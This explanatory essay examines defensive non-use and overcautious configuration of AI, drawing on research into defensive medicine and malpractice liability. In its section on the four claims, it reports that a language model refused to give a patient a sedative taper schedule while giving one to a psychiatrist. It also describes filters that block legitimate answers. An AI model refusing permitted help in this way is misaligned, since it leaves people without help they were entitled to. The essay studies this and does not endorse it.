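# Defensive Non-Use and Overcautious Configuration of AI in Organisations

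## Defensive behaviour and how it could shape an organisation's use of AI

Defensive behaviour means acting, or failing to act, mainly to reduce one's own exposure to blame or liability. The best-known example is a doctor who orders a test mainly to guard against a lawsuit. Fear of lawsuits or bad publicity could similarly lead a hospital, bank or public agency to turn down an artificial intelligence (AI) system that would have helped people, or to restrict it so much that it works badly. The people who then go without help seldom learn that they could have had it, so this harm would be hard to see even if it were common.

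In an invented example, a regional hospital group runs a night-time advice line for discharged patients. Its nurses cannot keep up with the messages, so the group is considering an AI assistant that reads the patient's record and answers questions about medicines, wounds and symptoms. The group could deploy the assistant as the supplier tested it. It could add a second model that blocks any answer mentioning a dose, a diagnosis or a drug interaction, and tells the patient to call a doctor instead. Or it could leave the line as it is, with a recorded message after midnight. The chief medical officer has to sign off on the choice. If the assistant recommends a wrong dose, there will be a transcript of the error and a record of the officer's approval, but if a patient hears the recorded message and later dies of sepsis, nobody is likely to connect the death with the decision not to deploy the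 assistant.

### From defensive medicine to defensive use of AI

The US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), a research agency that served Congress, studied this motive in doctors. Its report *Defensive Medicine and Medical Malpractice* (1994) responded to concern in Congress that fear of lawsuits was adding, by some estimates, $20 billion to national health spending. OTA defined defensive medicine as ordering tests, procedures or visits (positive defensive medicine), or avoiding high-risk patients or procedures (negative defensive medicine), primarily to reduce the risk of malpractice liability.

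Fear of a lawsuit has to be the primary motive but not the only one, so a doctor who orders a scan mostly from fear and partly from curiosity still counts as acting defensively. The doctor need not be aware of the motive. A habit that began as protection against lawsuits can become custom, and later doctors follow it without knowing where it came from. The act may also be good for the patient. OTA asked panels of cardiologists, obstetricians and surgeons for situations in which the threat of a lawsuit would strongly influence a doctor's decision. They named more than 75, and every one involved a patient with a probably minor complaint and a small chance of something serious. An extra test in such a case has a small but positive expected benefit.

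Research on managers uses a stricter definition. Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2018), in *C. Y. A*, call a decision defensive when a manager believes one option is best for the organisation but deliberately picks a second-best one to protect themselves. Their example is a manager who has already decided what to do but hires consultants so that someone else can take the blame. This definition requires a conscious motive and a loss to the organisation, neither of which OTA required.

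A useful definition for AI takes the motive from OTA and the loss from Artinger and colleagues. Defensive non-use means not using an AI system, mainly to avoid blame or liability, when using it would be expected to do more good than harm. An overcautious configuration is a set of settings, filters, rules or review steps that lowers an AI system's risk of blame but raises total expected harm. This second definition doesn't depend on motive. A committee can choose an overcautious configuration through an honest miscalculation, and the configuration is defensive only if fear of blame was the main reason for it.

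Two other terms describe the system without implying that the choice was wise or unwise. A degraded configuration does its task worse than the original because of what the organisation removed or added, though the change may still be justified. An untested configuration has been changed since its evaluation, so the evaluation no longer describes it. If the hospital group reads a good trial of the assistant, then cuts off the assistant's access to patient records and adds the blocking model, its patients will use a system that nobody has tested and that might be safer or worse than the version in the trial.

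### Other reasons for staying away

An organisation may avoid or restrict AI for reasons that have little to do with blame. In principle, the decision is defensive if the organisation would have chosen differently had nobody been able to blame it and everything else stayed the same. In practice, nobody can rerun a decision under those conditions, and borderline cases are hard to classify.

Caution can be justified even when the motive for it is bad. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026), which tests how language models handle clinical questions, includes control cases in which holding back is correct. In one, someone asks for a specific insulin dose when the patient's correction factor (how far one unit lowers that patient's blood sugar) is unknown. Suppose the hospital group blocks such answers only because its chief medical officer wants to avoid a lawsuit. The motive is defensive, but the block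 prevents more harm than it causes, so the configuration is not overcautious.

Researchers can conclude that an organisation avoids AI out of fear when it just has little need for it. A clinic that gets four calls a night, all answered by a nurse, gains little from an AI assistant. Its manager might still tell a researcher that the clinic doesn't use one because of "legal risk", since that sounds more considered than never having got round to it. The researcher would then wrongly record defensive non-use in the survey.

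Lack of skill produces much the same behaviour as fear of blame. Interviewees in *Making Sense of AI Limitations* (2025) described colleagues who use AI "to write emails but not for important reports", and workplaces where it hardly features in important decisions. Fear of blame could explain both, but the interviews also contain a simpler explanation, that people fear what they do not know. Training might remove that fear, but a change in the law would not.

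Cost is the hardest reason to separate from defensiveness, because liability is itself a cost. According to OTA, the most frequently cited examples of negative defensive medicine were family doctors and obstetricians who stopped delivering babies, and they may have done so because of the price of malpractice insurance. An insurer might likewise charge the hospital group a higher premium if it deploys the assistant. If the premium reflects all the harm the assistant is likely to add or prevent, deciding against the assistant because of the premium is ordinary prudence. If the premium reflects only the harm that somebody can sue over, the group's accountants will make the same choice that a defensive manager would, even if nobody is afraid of being sued.

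The label "defensive" can also be politically useful. Lincoln and Arkush write in *Defensive Medicine*, published for the advocacy group Public Citizen, that the supposedly massive cost of defensive medicine is the main claim made by people who want to limit malpractice liability. A company that wants protection from lawsuits over its AI has a similar reason to describe other people's caution as fear.

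### Where the blame falls

Suppose a hospital's AI assistant gives a wrong answer and a patient is hurt. The patient has the answer in writing, an expert can say what a correct answer would have been, and the hospital's files show who approved the system. Attributable harm is harm like this, which people can trace to the organisation's decision and may blame the organisation for.

Now suppose the filter blocks a correct answer. The patient sees a polite suggestion to call a doctor and can't know what the assistant would have written. Many patients will call a doctor and be fine. Some would have got worse whatever anyone told them. The blocked answer would have saved a few, but no one can tell them apart from the rest.

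The officer who signs would therefore be the subject of any inquiry, while the benefits go to patients' health and the hospital's budget. Working with AI may make this worse for the person in charge. In the experiments of *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), people judging a bad moral outcome assigned more responsibility to a human who had teamed up with an AI than to one who had teamed up with another human. According to The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Unlimited Liability*, it is also standard for AI suppliers to disclaim liability for errors in their contracts, which leaves the risk with the firm that deploys the product. One interviewee in *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (2025) described adoption as "at your own peril" and thought that judges might hesitate to rely on AI because a wrong decision could hurt them in a later election.

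Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care, and anyone who harms somebody through it owes compensation. The standard of care defines what counts as reasonable. For doctors, it depends heavily on what other doctors do. A Harvard study of New York hospital records, quoted in The Doctors Company's *An “Epidemic” of Medical Malpractice?*, defined negligence as care below "the standard expected of physicians in their community". Under product liability law, manufacturers and sellers are responsible for harm from a defective product, in some cases without proof that anyone was careless. In US disputes over a product's design, an important question is whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk.

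A standard that follows common practice favours whatever most organisations already do. While few hospitals have an AI assistant on the night line, a hospital without one is following common practice. However, according to a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), there is little case law on the subject, and failing to adopt a tool could eventually count as a harmful decision.

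American law is also generally easier on people who do nothing than on people who help badly, because it imposes no general duty to rescue a stranger but requires anyone who starts to help to do so with care. In *Defensive AI*, a draft legal article, Gringras illustrates this with a 1935 New York case. A woman fell ill in a department store, the staff moved her to the store's infirmary, and she died there six hours later. The store had owed her no medical care, but by moving her it had cut her off from passers-by who might have called an ambulance. Gringras argues that a chatbot which gives a worried patient a soothing half-answer does something similar, and that its maker could be liable for what the answer left out. He leaves open whether courts will accept this. If they do, and if they extend it to organisations that deploy such systems, the recorded message would be the hospital group's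 legally safest choice, and the heavily filtered assistant would be riskier than the officer supposes.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Without the filter, the hospital group's assistant harms 20 patients a year through wrong answers, and all 20 harms are attributable. With the filter, it harms only 4 this way, but it also refuses 400 legitimate requests. Of those refusals, 6% end in harm that an answer would have prevented, which adds 24 patients. The filter therefore cuts attributable harm by 80%, from 20 patients to 4, but raises total harm by 40%, from 20 to 28. The hospital's incident reports will show the drop in attributable harm but not the increase in total harm.

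Whether the filter is worthwhile depends on the share of refusals that end in harm, put here at 6%. The filter prevents 16 harms but causes 400 refusals, so it breaks even if 4% of those refusals (16) end in harm. Below that rate, it prevents more harms than it causes.

| Configuration | Harms from wrong answers | Harms after refusals | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No filter | 20 | 0 | 20 |
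| Filter, 6% of refusals end in harm | 4 | 24 | 28 |
| Filter, 4% | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Filter, 2% | 4 | 8 | 12 |

The table treats every harm as equally bad. If the average harm after a refusal were half as serious as the average harm from a wrong answer, the break-even rate would double to 8%. The percentage must also exclude patients who would have got worse anyway, so counting refused patients who later turned up in the emergency department would not measure it. An officer who honestly wants to minimise total harm could guess 2% or 6% with about equal justification.

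Suppose an officer wants only to minimise blame, and investigators trace a share *q* of the harms after refusals back to the filter. At the 6% rate, the officer compares 20 attributable harms without the filter to 4 + 24*q* with it, and prefers the filter as long as *q* is below two thirds. Even if the hospital traced half of these harms, the officer would still prefer the filter, although it causes more harm overall.

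There is some reason to think *q* could rise. Gringras points out in *Defensive AI* that chat systems keep exact, time-stamped transcripts, and that a court could put the same question to the same model in a form that gets a full answer. A doctor's failure to mention something in conversation leaves no comparable record.

### The case for liability

Fear of liability may also be working as intended. A hospital that replaces night nurses with an assistant saves on wages, while its patients bear the harm from any errors. Liability makes the hospital pay for part of that harm, which gives its managers a reason to test the system, monitor its answers and withdraw it if it performs badly. Many organisations seem to need this incentive, since most do not continuously audit the output of the AI systems they have deployed, according to The Pennsylvania Gazette. On this view, the 2% row of the table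 is the normal case, and complaints about defensive AI are mostly objections to having to be careful.

In *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns*, Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned more than a thousand US managers to see different proposed AI regulations. According to Larsen's summary, *How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices?*, information about regulation made managers attach more importance to safety, privacy, bias and transparency, and lowered their intention to adopt AI. The managers may have been giving up on careless projects or on useful ones, and their stated intentions don't show which.

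Liability can also improve the AI tool itself. *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (Luan, Singh and Dai, 2026) analyses a 2024 US rule that bars federally funded healthcare providers from discriminating through clinical algorithms. In the paper's mathematical model, an AI firm chooses how accurate its tool will be for an advantaged and a disadvantaged group of patients, and a doctor then decides case by case whether to consult it. The doctor pays a liability cost for following a wrong recommendation for a patient in the disadvantaged group if the tool is less accurate for that group.

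A stripped-down version, without the other costs and payments that come with each use, shows why use drops at first. The right treatment is worth *b* to the patient and the wrong one is worth nothing. A doctor working alone picks the right one with probability *p*, and a doctor who follows the tool does so with probability *ρ*, the tool's accuracy. The patient gains from the tool whenever *ρ* is larger than *p*. Now add a liability cost *ℓ* for following a wrong recommendation. The doctor will consult the tool only if

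*ρb* − (1 − *ρ*)*ℓ* > *pb*.

If the tool is right 90% of the time and the liability cost equals *b*, the left side is 0.8*b*. So the doctor stops consulting the tool whenever they are already between 80% and 90% sure, even though using it would be better for the patient.

Luan and colleagues find that as liability rises further, the firm invests more in accuracy for the disadvantaged group. Past a certain threshold, it switches to a design that is equally accurate for both groups, which removes the doctor's exposure to liability. Use for disadvantaged patients then recovers. The result is theoretical and covers liability for discrimination but not malpractice. Still, it shows that an early drop in AI use is not enough to prove that liability is harmful, since the same pressure may later lead to a better tool.

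Sceptics reply that real liability is too erratic for this. *Safer not to know?* (Alexander, Smith and Ivanek, 2023), a study of AI in the food industry, cites the economist Kip Viscusi, who argued that large and unpredictable costs make product liability "a barrier to innovations that would reduce accidents".

Much of the disagreement is about which harms the liability covers. If the hospital group had to pay for all 28 harms in the example, it would look for the configuration with the smallest total, and higher awards would give it more reason to do so. If it pays only for the 4 or the 20 that people can trace, higher awards give it more reason to use the filter, however much harm the refusals cause. Cutting all awards would weaken both the incentive to use the filter and the incentive to test the assistant.

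### Four claims

The argument that fear of blame does hidden damage through AI consists of four claims, and any of them could fail while the others hold:

1. Fear of blame or liability changes what organisations and their staff do.
2. Where AI is concerned, the change takes the form of non-use or restriction.
3. The non-use or restriction does more harm than it prevents.
4. Nobody records that harm.

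No study appears to have tested the whole chain for AI, or to have measured how much liability leads organisations to configure AI overcautiously. Some studies come close to testing one part of the chain.

The first claim has the most support, though much of it comes from outside AI. Artinger and colleagues surveyed 950 managers in a large German public administration. On average, the managers called 2.5 of their ten most important decisions of the past year defensive, and 80% admitted to at least one. Defensive decisions were more common in teams that responded to failure by looking for someone to blame. The data are self-reported, and the link with blame is a correlation. A later experiment offers stronger evidence of cause. In *Coping with uncertainty* (2025), Artinger, Marx-Fleck and colleagues gave scenarios to 315 managers and found more defensive decisions when it felt unsafe to speak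 up and the leader did not come across as authentic. When government officials do nothing, or do something less useful, for fear of personal loss, lawyers call it "defensive administration", the subject of Battini and Decarolis's *Defensive Administration*.

For *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 freelancers to categorise images with the help of AI recommendations. He told some of them that the person deciding on further work would see how often they had switched to the AI's answer. These workers switched in 26.2% of cases, compared with 30.5% among those whose switching stayed private, and their accuracy was 76.4% rather than 79.1%. This happened even though they knew the evaluator had been told to judge them only on expected accuracy. Almog could measure the loss because he had the correct answers, which an ordinary employer would not have. However, these workers feared making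 a poor impression and faced no risk of being sued.

The second claim is weaker, because fear can also lead people to use AI. *Explainability matters* (2025) argues that when a system's reasoning is opaque, doctors have an incentive to follow it whatever its accuracy, because doing so is defensible. *Would I regret being different?* (2025) discusses people who may delegate to an algorithm to shift blame onto it. In *Defensive medicine in the era of artificial intelligence*, Natale, an Italian legal scholar, expects AI to bring new forms of defensive medicine, including unnecessary tests.

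The closest to direct evidence of non-use comes from Alexander and colleagues, and it concerns a different fear, that of being liable for what one knows. A camera system that guides a weeding robot might also detect faecal contamination on a crop. The farm then has to pay for a clean-up or a recall, or face the charge that it knew and did nothing. A farm without the camera is less exposed to liability, and the better the system works, the stronger this reason to avoid it. A small number of the 66 interviewees described situations of this kind, and the interviews suggested that lawyers may at times advise clients against adoption. Forty-five of the interviewees were connected with the research institute that funded the work. Alexander and colleagues say their data cannot show how much this fear matters compared with other obstacles such as cost, and they also heard of companies that adopt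 every new tool to protect their brand.

The third claim depends mostly on how much harm missing advice causes. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a benchmark built on real medical consultations, found that most of the potential harm from AI recommendations came from errors of omission. So a system whose advice is correct can still cause harm by leaving things out. The benchmark did not compare restricted and unrestricted versions of one system in use, which is the comparison the hospital group would need.

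On the fourth claim, Gringras comes closest to naming the problem. IatroBench scores harm from what a model says separately from harm from what it leaves out. He compares the models' behaviour to defensive medicine and calls it "defensive AI", but he means the models that developers train, not the restrictions that a hospital adds. In one pair of cases, a patient whose psychiatrist had retired had ten days of the sedative alprazolam left and asked how to taper off it. Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, warned of the danger of stopping suddenly and suggested ways to get a prescription, but refused to give a schedule in all five graded answers. When a psychiatrist asked, it gave one every time. Gringras predicted that models with more safety training would show a wider gap between patients and doctors. The five models he could compare showed no sign of this, and he did not test liability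 as a cause.

Gringras also compared two ways of scoring the answers: a detailed evaluation that followed a protocol written by a physician, and a standard AI judge with a simpler rubric. In 87% of the cases where the detailed evaluation found some harm from omission, the judge recorded none. Two physicians who used the simpler rubric agreed with the judge about as well as they agreed with each other. He attributes the missed harm to the rubric, which limits how badly a refusal can score if it refers the patient to help that is actually available. The physicians' scores could also suggest that the detailed evaluation was too harsh.

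## What doctors say when asked about defensive medicine

Much of the evidence that fear of lawsuits changes behaviour comes from surveys of doctors. In one American survey, 93% of doctors said they practised defensive medicine. In another, fewer than 8% of diagnostic procedures appeared to be defensive. Both could be right, since the first figure counts doctors and the second counts procedures, but doctors' answers also depend heavily on how researchers ask the question.

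### The Pennsylvania survey

In May 2003, David Studdert of the Harvard School of Public Health and colleagues surveyed Pennsylvania doctors in six specialties with a high risk of malpractice claims: emergency medicine, general surgery, orthopaedic surgery, neurosurgery, obstetrics and gynaecology, and radiology. The state was in an insurance crisis. Several insurers had left the market, and the largest one charged general surgeons $72,518 for a standard policy, up from $33,684 in 2000, according to HealthDay's *Doctors' Legal Woes Changing U.S. Health Care*. The researchers wanted to know whether doctors unsure about the price and availability of cover would practise more defensively.

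The medical journal JAMA published the results in 2005, and the figures here come from its press release on Newswise. Of the 824 doctors who replied (a 65% response rate), 93% reported practising defensive medicine, and 92% reported ordering extra tests, performing diagnostic procedures or referring patients to other doctors. Among the doctors who described their most recent defensive act, 43% named clinically unnecessary imaging. In the previous three years, 42% of respondents had restricted their practice, for example by giving up trauma surgery or avoiding patients who had complex problems or seemed likely to sue.

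Defensive practices varied by specialty. Chan reports in *Defensive Medicine Practices in Pennsylvania are Common* that 70% of the 148 emergency doctors "often" ordered more tests than were medically indicated, compared with 59% of doctors in the other specialties. But only 13% of the emergency doctors avoided high-risk patients, compared with 39% of the others. This is presumably because emergency doctors can't choose their patients, so they have to rely on tests for protection.

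Defensive practice correlated strongly with doctors' lack of confidence in their insurance and with how burdensome they found the premiums. These doctors were high-risk specialists in an unusually bad year, so the 93% figure is a poor guide to what paediatricians do in a calmer year.

### The OTA scenarios

About a decade earlier, OTA had surveyed doctors less directly. Working with the professional societies of cardiologists, surgeons and obstetricians, it sent surveys to 5,865 doctors, and the average response rate was 60%. Each doctor read about hypothetical patients and chose what to do for them and why. Nothing in the materials suggested that the study was about malpractice, and concern about malpractice was one of five reasons listed for each possible action.

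OTA concluded from the answers that "certainly less than 8 percent" of diagnostic procedures were likely to be caused primarily by conscious concern about malpractice liability. This is a share of procedures, not doctors. It excludes procedures for which fear was a secondary reason, and habits whose defensive origin the doctor has forgotten. It also covers only diagnosis, so it doesn't reflect a surgeon's decision to stop operating on high-risk patients.

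OTA thought that even this figure overestimated conscious defensive testing, because it had deliberately used scenarios in which fear of lawsuits was likely to matter. But 8% is an upper limit for diagnostic procedures overall, and OTA believed that defensive medicine was a major problem in some clinical situations, where the share could be much higher.

Many of the doctors chose aggressive testing when expert panels considered a more conservative approach acceptable. Most of them said they did so mainly because the tests were medically indicated. The main dispute about the OTA figure is probably whether to believe them. If they were right about their reasons, most of this testing would continue even if there were no malpractice suits.

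### Why the figures differ

Most of the gap could come from counting doctors rather than tests. Suppose that 100 doctors each order 1,000 tests a year, and that 93 of them each order 50 of their tests mainly from fear of a lawsuit. Then 93% of the doctors practise defensive medicine, but only 4.65% of the tests are defensive.

Figures are especially high when doctors are asked whether they have *ever* acted defensively, since a single unnecessary scan in 20 years would count. In *Defensive medicine practices and workplace violence among physicians in tertiary healthcare settings* (2026), 323 of 340 Egyptian doctors (95%) reported at least one defensive practice during their careers.

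Nahed, Babu and colleagues (2012), in *Malpractice Liability and Defensive Medicine*, asked American neurosurgeons about defensive imaging in several ways. In the survey, 98% said they ordered additional imaging for defensive purposes at least rarely, 57% said they did so very often or always, and 13% said always. Asked about imaging done *solely* to reduce the risk of a lawsuit, 72% said they had ordered it. Any of these figures could be reported as the share of neurosurgeons who practise defensive medicine.

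Different units don't fully explain the gap between the estimates. *Physician spending and subsequent risk of malpractice claims* (2015) reports that doctors in Massachusetts attributed 20 to 30% of their imaging to defensive motives. That is several times as high as OTA's figure, although both are shares of procedures.

Some of the remaining difference probably comes from what the question brings to mind. Sayyad, Levi and colleagues (2024), in *Defensive Medicine in an Emergency Department*, surveyed 47 doctors at a Jerusalem hospital about a blood test for troponin, a protein that can indicate heart damage, without telling them what the study was for. Nearly all said the main reason for ordering the test in their department was to diagnose an acute heart problem, and none chose fear of malpractice. But when asked about patients without heart symptoms, 38% chose fear of malpractice.

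More than half of the department's troponin tests that month (1,396 of 2,427) were for patients whose main complaint was not cardiac. When the doctors answered the general question, they seem to have described what the test is for rather than why they usually order it. OTA's doctors may have done something similar when they said that a test was medically indicated.

Sayyad and colleagues also asked whether doctors would order fewer troponin tests if nobody worried about lawsuits. More than half said yes, and most of those expected a drop of 20 or 30%. The average expected drop across all 47 doctors is about 17%, counting those who named no reduction as zero. If the doctors' guesses are right, fear of lawsuits could account for roughly a sixth of the tests even if it is no doctor's main reason for ordering them in general.

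Doctors who want limits on malpractice liability also have a political reason to exaggerate how much defensive medicine they practise. A Pennsylvania surgeon whose premium had just doubled, for example, had an interest in reporting a lot of it. Nahed and colleagues even told the neurosurgeons the purpose of their survey beforehand.

Only 31% of the neurosurgeons replied, and Nahed and colleagues acknowledge that these may have been the more worried ones. Even if none of the neurosurgeons who didn't reply had ever ordered imaging solely for defensive reasons, the 72% would fall only to about 22% of everyone invited. Under the same assumption, the Pennsylvania figure would fall from 93% to about 60%. The behaviour would therefore not be rare in either group, though this calculation doesn't correct for any exaggeration by the doctors who did reply.

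No such limit is available for some recent surveys. *Defensive medicine practices and attitudes toward malpractice among physicians in Jordan* (2026) used an openly shared survey link, so its response rate could not be calculated.

Scenario surveys also have biases, which can go in either direction. OTA worried that listing malpractice as a possible reason might prompt doctors to choose it. Without a list, however, doctors might treat the survey like a medical exam and give only clinical reasons.

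Neither scenario surveys nor direct questions can detect a practice that began out of fear but has become customary. An early paper, *The Defensive Practice of Medicine*, gives skull X-rays of children who have fallen as the most common example of defensive practice. Critics alleged that the result would not affect treatment unless the child had certain neurological signs. A doctor who orders the X-ray only because everyone else at the hospital does would sincerely tick "medically indicated" in a scenario survey, and would say no if a researcher asked whether it was defensive.

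Chan, citing Studdert and colleagues, points out that a defensive habit such as ordering an X-ray can become the legal standard of care. A doctor who skips the X-ray then runs a real legal risk.

### Fear of lawsuits and the actual risk

In *Physicians' personal malpractice experiences are not related to defensive clinical practices*, Glassman and colleagues found that doctors' personal experience of claims did not predict defensive choices, as one might expect it to if lawsuits cause defensive practice. They sent clinical scenarios, designed to draw out as many defensive tests and procedures as possible, to 1,540 cardiologists, surgeons, obstetrician-gynaecologists and internists in private practice in an eastern US state. All had been with the same malpractice insurer for at least five years, and 835 (54%) replied. Chan reports that the Pennsylvania survey also found no correlation between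 personal experience of claims and defensive practice.

Surveys in other countries have linked malpractice claims to defensive practice. In *Defensive Medicine in Israel*, doctors previously exposed to lawsuits reported more defensive practice. *Defensive medicine practices as a result of malpractice claims*, a 2023 survey of 1,797 Egyptian doctors, found that those who had faced a claim scored about 5 points higher on a 100-point scale of defensive practice, after adjusting for age and sex. Physical violence at work was associated with a slightly larger difference, 5.6 points, so some of what these doctors call defensive may have little to do with lawsuits.

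It isn't clear why the results conflict. Doctors who have been through a lawsuit may be quicker to describe their own testing as defensive, which would affect a survey that asks openly about defensive medicine more than one that uses scenarios. But Studdert and colleagues also asked openly and found no link. Differences between the legal systems might also matter.

Glassman's result doesn't show that doctors ignore the threat of lawsuits, because comparing doctors who have been sued with doctors who haven't would miss any fear the two groups share. Doctors in the same state hear about the same large verdicts, and OTA suggested that they may react to the news as strongly as to a claim against themselves or a colleague. It also suggested that a doctor facing a small risk might be almost as defensive as one facing a larger risk, especially where extra tests cost the doctor nothing or bring in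 money.

*Physicians' Fears of Malpractice Lawsuits are Not Assuaged by Tort Reforms* (Carrier, Reschovsky and colleagues, 2010) supports this explanation. It compared a nationally representative survey of US doctors with more objective measures of risk in each state, including malpractice premiums and state law. Doctors were very worried about lawsuits even in states where the risk was low. The paper suggests that malpractice suits are a "dread risk", a frightening event whose likelihood people tend to overestimate. OTA had also found that doctors overestimate their chance of being sued, and that many expected a lawsuit to harm them emotionally and professionally as well as financially.

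The fear of being sued has some basis, because lawsuits are common in some specialties. Nahed and colleagues cite a study in which 19.1% of neurosurgeons faced a malpractice claim each year.

*High Physician Concern About Malpractice Risk Predicts More Aggressive Diagnostic Testing*, a later study by Carrier and colleagues (2013), tested whether fear predicts what doctors actually do. In a 2008 survey, doctors had stated how much they worried about malpractice. As Cardiovascular Business' *Let the evidence show* describes, the researchers linked these answers to records from 2007 to 2009 for those doctors' patients in Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people. The doctors did not have to report their own testing, which avoids one of the main weaknesses of the Pennsylvania survey.

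Doctors who were highly concerned about malpractice suits ordered advanced imaging for 11.5% of patients with headache, compared with 8.5% for doctors with medium concern and 6.4% for those with low concern, according to *Fear of lawsuits linked to MDs' decisions*. I.M. Matters' *Fear of malpractice suits prompts more tests, emergency department referrals* (2013) reports that the more worried doctors were also more likely to send patients with chest pain to the emergency department, but less likely to order a stress test for them. State-level measures of actual liability risk were not consistently related to testing.

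If fear of lawsuits explained the whole difference in headache imaging, it would account for about 44% of the scans that the most worried doctors ordered (5.1 of every 11.5). That is far more than 8%, but it covers only one test and the most worried doctors. Fear of lawsuits may also not explain the whole difference. A doctor who is especially anxious about missing a serious illness might worry more about lawsuits and also order more scans, and might order those extra scans even in a country where nobody sued.

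### Motive, frequency and harm

Surveys are the most direct way to learn about motives, since a billing record shows that a doctor ordered a scan but not why. They establish fairly well that many doctors fear lawsuits and believe this fear affects their work, but not what those doctors would do without it. American doctors paid for each service also earn money from extra tests. *Study of Defensive Medical Practices and Procedures*, a 1995 review by the Joint Commission on Health Care for the Virginia legislature, lists this income among the competing explanations. Doctors may find it easier to tell a researcher about their fear of lawsuits than about the income. The same difficulty arises when companies name legal risk as their reason for avoiding AI.

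Doctors' estimates of frequency are even less reliable. Sayyad and colleagues asked the Jerusalem doctors how many troponin tests their department performed each month. Nearly a third put the number above 10,000, at least four times the true figure. People who misjudge the total this badly are unlikely to know what share is defensive, so the 17% reduction implied by their answers is only a rough guess.

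Surveys are least informative about harm, because a patient may have benefited from a test that the doctor calls unnecessary. In Jerusalem, 17% of the patients without cardiac complaints had raised troponin levels, compared with 21% of those with such complaints. Some of the 17% may have had a heart problem that the doctors would otherwise have missed. In others, kidney failure or sepsis may have raised the level, and the result may have led to pointless further tests. The questionnaire can't distinguish between these patients, and the study did not track what each test led to.

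Harm to patients whom doctors turn away is even harder to measure, because a survey of doctors doesn't reach them. The 42% of Pennsylvania respondents who had restricted their practice may have sent patients to more experienced colleagues, which could have improved their care, or left them with nobody nearby. Nahed and colleagues describe the second outcome in Chester County, Pennsylvania, which had no full-time neurosurgeon during the state's malpractice crisis. Ambulances had to take people with acute injuries to another county, and two patients died during the one-hour journey. Even here, it is uncertain whether a local neurosurgeon would have saved them, or whether the county would have had one if insurance had been cheaper.

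## What doctors do when the threat of lawsuits falls

Doctors who report practising defensively, as 93% did in Pennsylvania, can only guess how they would practise if nobody could sue them. Differences in American law let researchers compare what doctors actually do when the threat of lawsuits varies. Over the past forty years, states have repeatedly made it harder or less rewarding to sue a doctor, and active-duty soldiers treated in military hospitals can't sue at all. Military hospitals provide about 5% less inpatient care to patients who can't sue. Results from the states are much less consistent, and doctors seem to have ordered more tests after some reforms.

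### Comparing states that changed their laws

The most studied reform is the damage cap, a legal limit on what a claimant can win, usually for pain and suffering. Other reforms limit lawyers' fees, let defendants pay in instalments, or stop a patient from collecting the whole award from a defendant only slightly at fault. Each new law creates a natural experiment because it changes conditions for doctors in one state but not for similar doctors elsewhere.

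Comparing states that have caps with states that don't can be misleading. Carrier and colleagues made this comparison and found that doctors in states with caps used some services more. According to I.M. Matters, they suspected reverse causality, because states where defensive medicine is a major concern may be more likely to adopt a cap. Comparing one state before and after its reform can also mislead, since imaging was growing across the country for other reasons.

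Difference-in-differences combines the two comparisons. In this invented example, one state adopts a cap and its neighbour doesn't:

| Scans per 1,000 patients | Before | After | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State with a new cap | 100 | 112 | +12 |
| Neighbour without a cap | 90 | 105 | +15 |

The cap reduced scans by an estimated 3 per 1,000 patients, or about 2.6%. The rate in the state with the cap rose by 12, from 100 to 112, but it would have risen by 15, to 115, if the state had followed its neighbour. The cap would appear to have failed if the state were compared only with its own past or only with its neighbour's current rate, because scans rose and the state's doctors still order more of them than the neighbour's doctors do.

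With many states and years, researchers estimate the same quantity by regression. In its simplest form, the model is

*Y*ₛₜ = *a*ₛ + *g*ₜ + *β* × *cap*ₛₜ + error,

where *Y*ₛₜ is the scan rate in state *s* and year *t*, *a*ₛ is the state's usual level, *g*ₜ is the change that all states share in that year, and *cap*ₛₜ is 1 when a cap is in force and 0 otherwise. The effect of the cap is *β*.

The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that scanning would have changed by the same amount in both states without the cap. Nobody can observe this, so researchers check whether scanning changed by similar amounts in both states in earlier years. If scanning had already been growing more slowly in the first state than in the second, the cap might not have caused the −3. The estimate is also wrong if something else that affects scanning, such as how hospitals are paid, changes in only one state at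 about the same time as the cap.

### Heart patients in the 1980s

*Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?* (Kessler and McClellan, 1996), the best-known study of this kind, analysed the records of all elderly Medicare patients treated for serious heart disease in 1984, 1987 and 1990. It compared trends in states that reformed their malpractice law with trends in states that didn't. Reforms that directly reduced liability, such as damage caps, lowered medical spending by 5 to 9% without substantially affecting mortality or complications.

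*The Effects of Liability Rules on Medical Practice* (Kessler, 1999) reports that reforms that limited liability only indirectly had no substantial effect on hospital spending in the year after the patient fell ill. The savings from direct reforms were larger for ischaemic heart disease, in which the heart muscle gets too little blood, than for heart attacks. Since ischaemic disease is less severe, more of these patients may have been borderline candidates for intensive treatment, which leaves more room for defensive decisions.

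The extra treatment may have saved some lives. Kessler estimates that it cost more than $500,000 for each additional patient who survived the year. At that price, a reform that saved $500 per patient would lead to less than one extra death per 1,000 patients. Health economists might think the savings justify the added risk, but patients whose insurers pay the bill might disagree.

Kessler also uses insurance to explain why defensive medicine exists. A doctor's malpractice insurer pays the award, and the premium depends only weakly on the doctor's own record. The patient's health insurer pays for the precautionary tests. Neither the doctor nor the patient therefore has much reason to weigh the cost of a test, but the doctor still has to go through the time and distress of defending a lawsuit. Kessler and McClellan used a model of these incentives to project that reducing the burden of legal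 defence by a quarter would cut the intensity of treatment for elderly heart patients by about 6%, though no state had tried such a reform.

Later researchers have had trouble confirming that caps reduced spending in the 1980s. *Damage Caps and Defensive Medicine* (Moghtaderi, Farmer and Black, 2017) recounts that the Congressional Budget Office at first found a 5.2% drop in Medicare's hospital spending after caps. But Medicare had introduced a new hospital payment system in 1984, and when the Office controlled for hospital prices before that date, the drop shrank to a statistically insignificant 1.6%. A Cato Institute research brief summarises a similar result from Paik, Black and Hyman. With controls like those of Kessler and McClellan, they found a drop of about the same size, but it fell to near zero when they added more controls. Neither reanalysis is limited to heart patients, so the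 original result could still be right for them, but it is much weaker evidence about medicine in general.

### More scans after the caps of the 2000s

Nine states, including Texas, Florida and Illinois, adopted damage caps between 2002 and 2005. Paik, Black and Hyman found that Medicare's spending on doctors' services in these states then rose by 4 to 5% relative to states without caps, while hospital spending did not change significantly. Supporters of caps had predicted that spending would fall.

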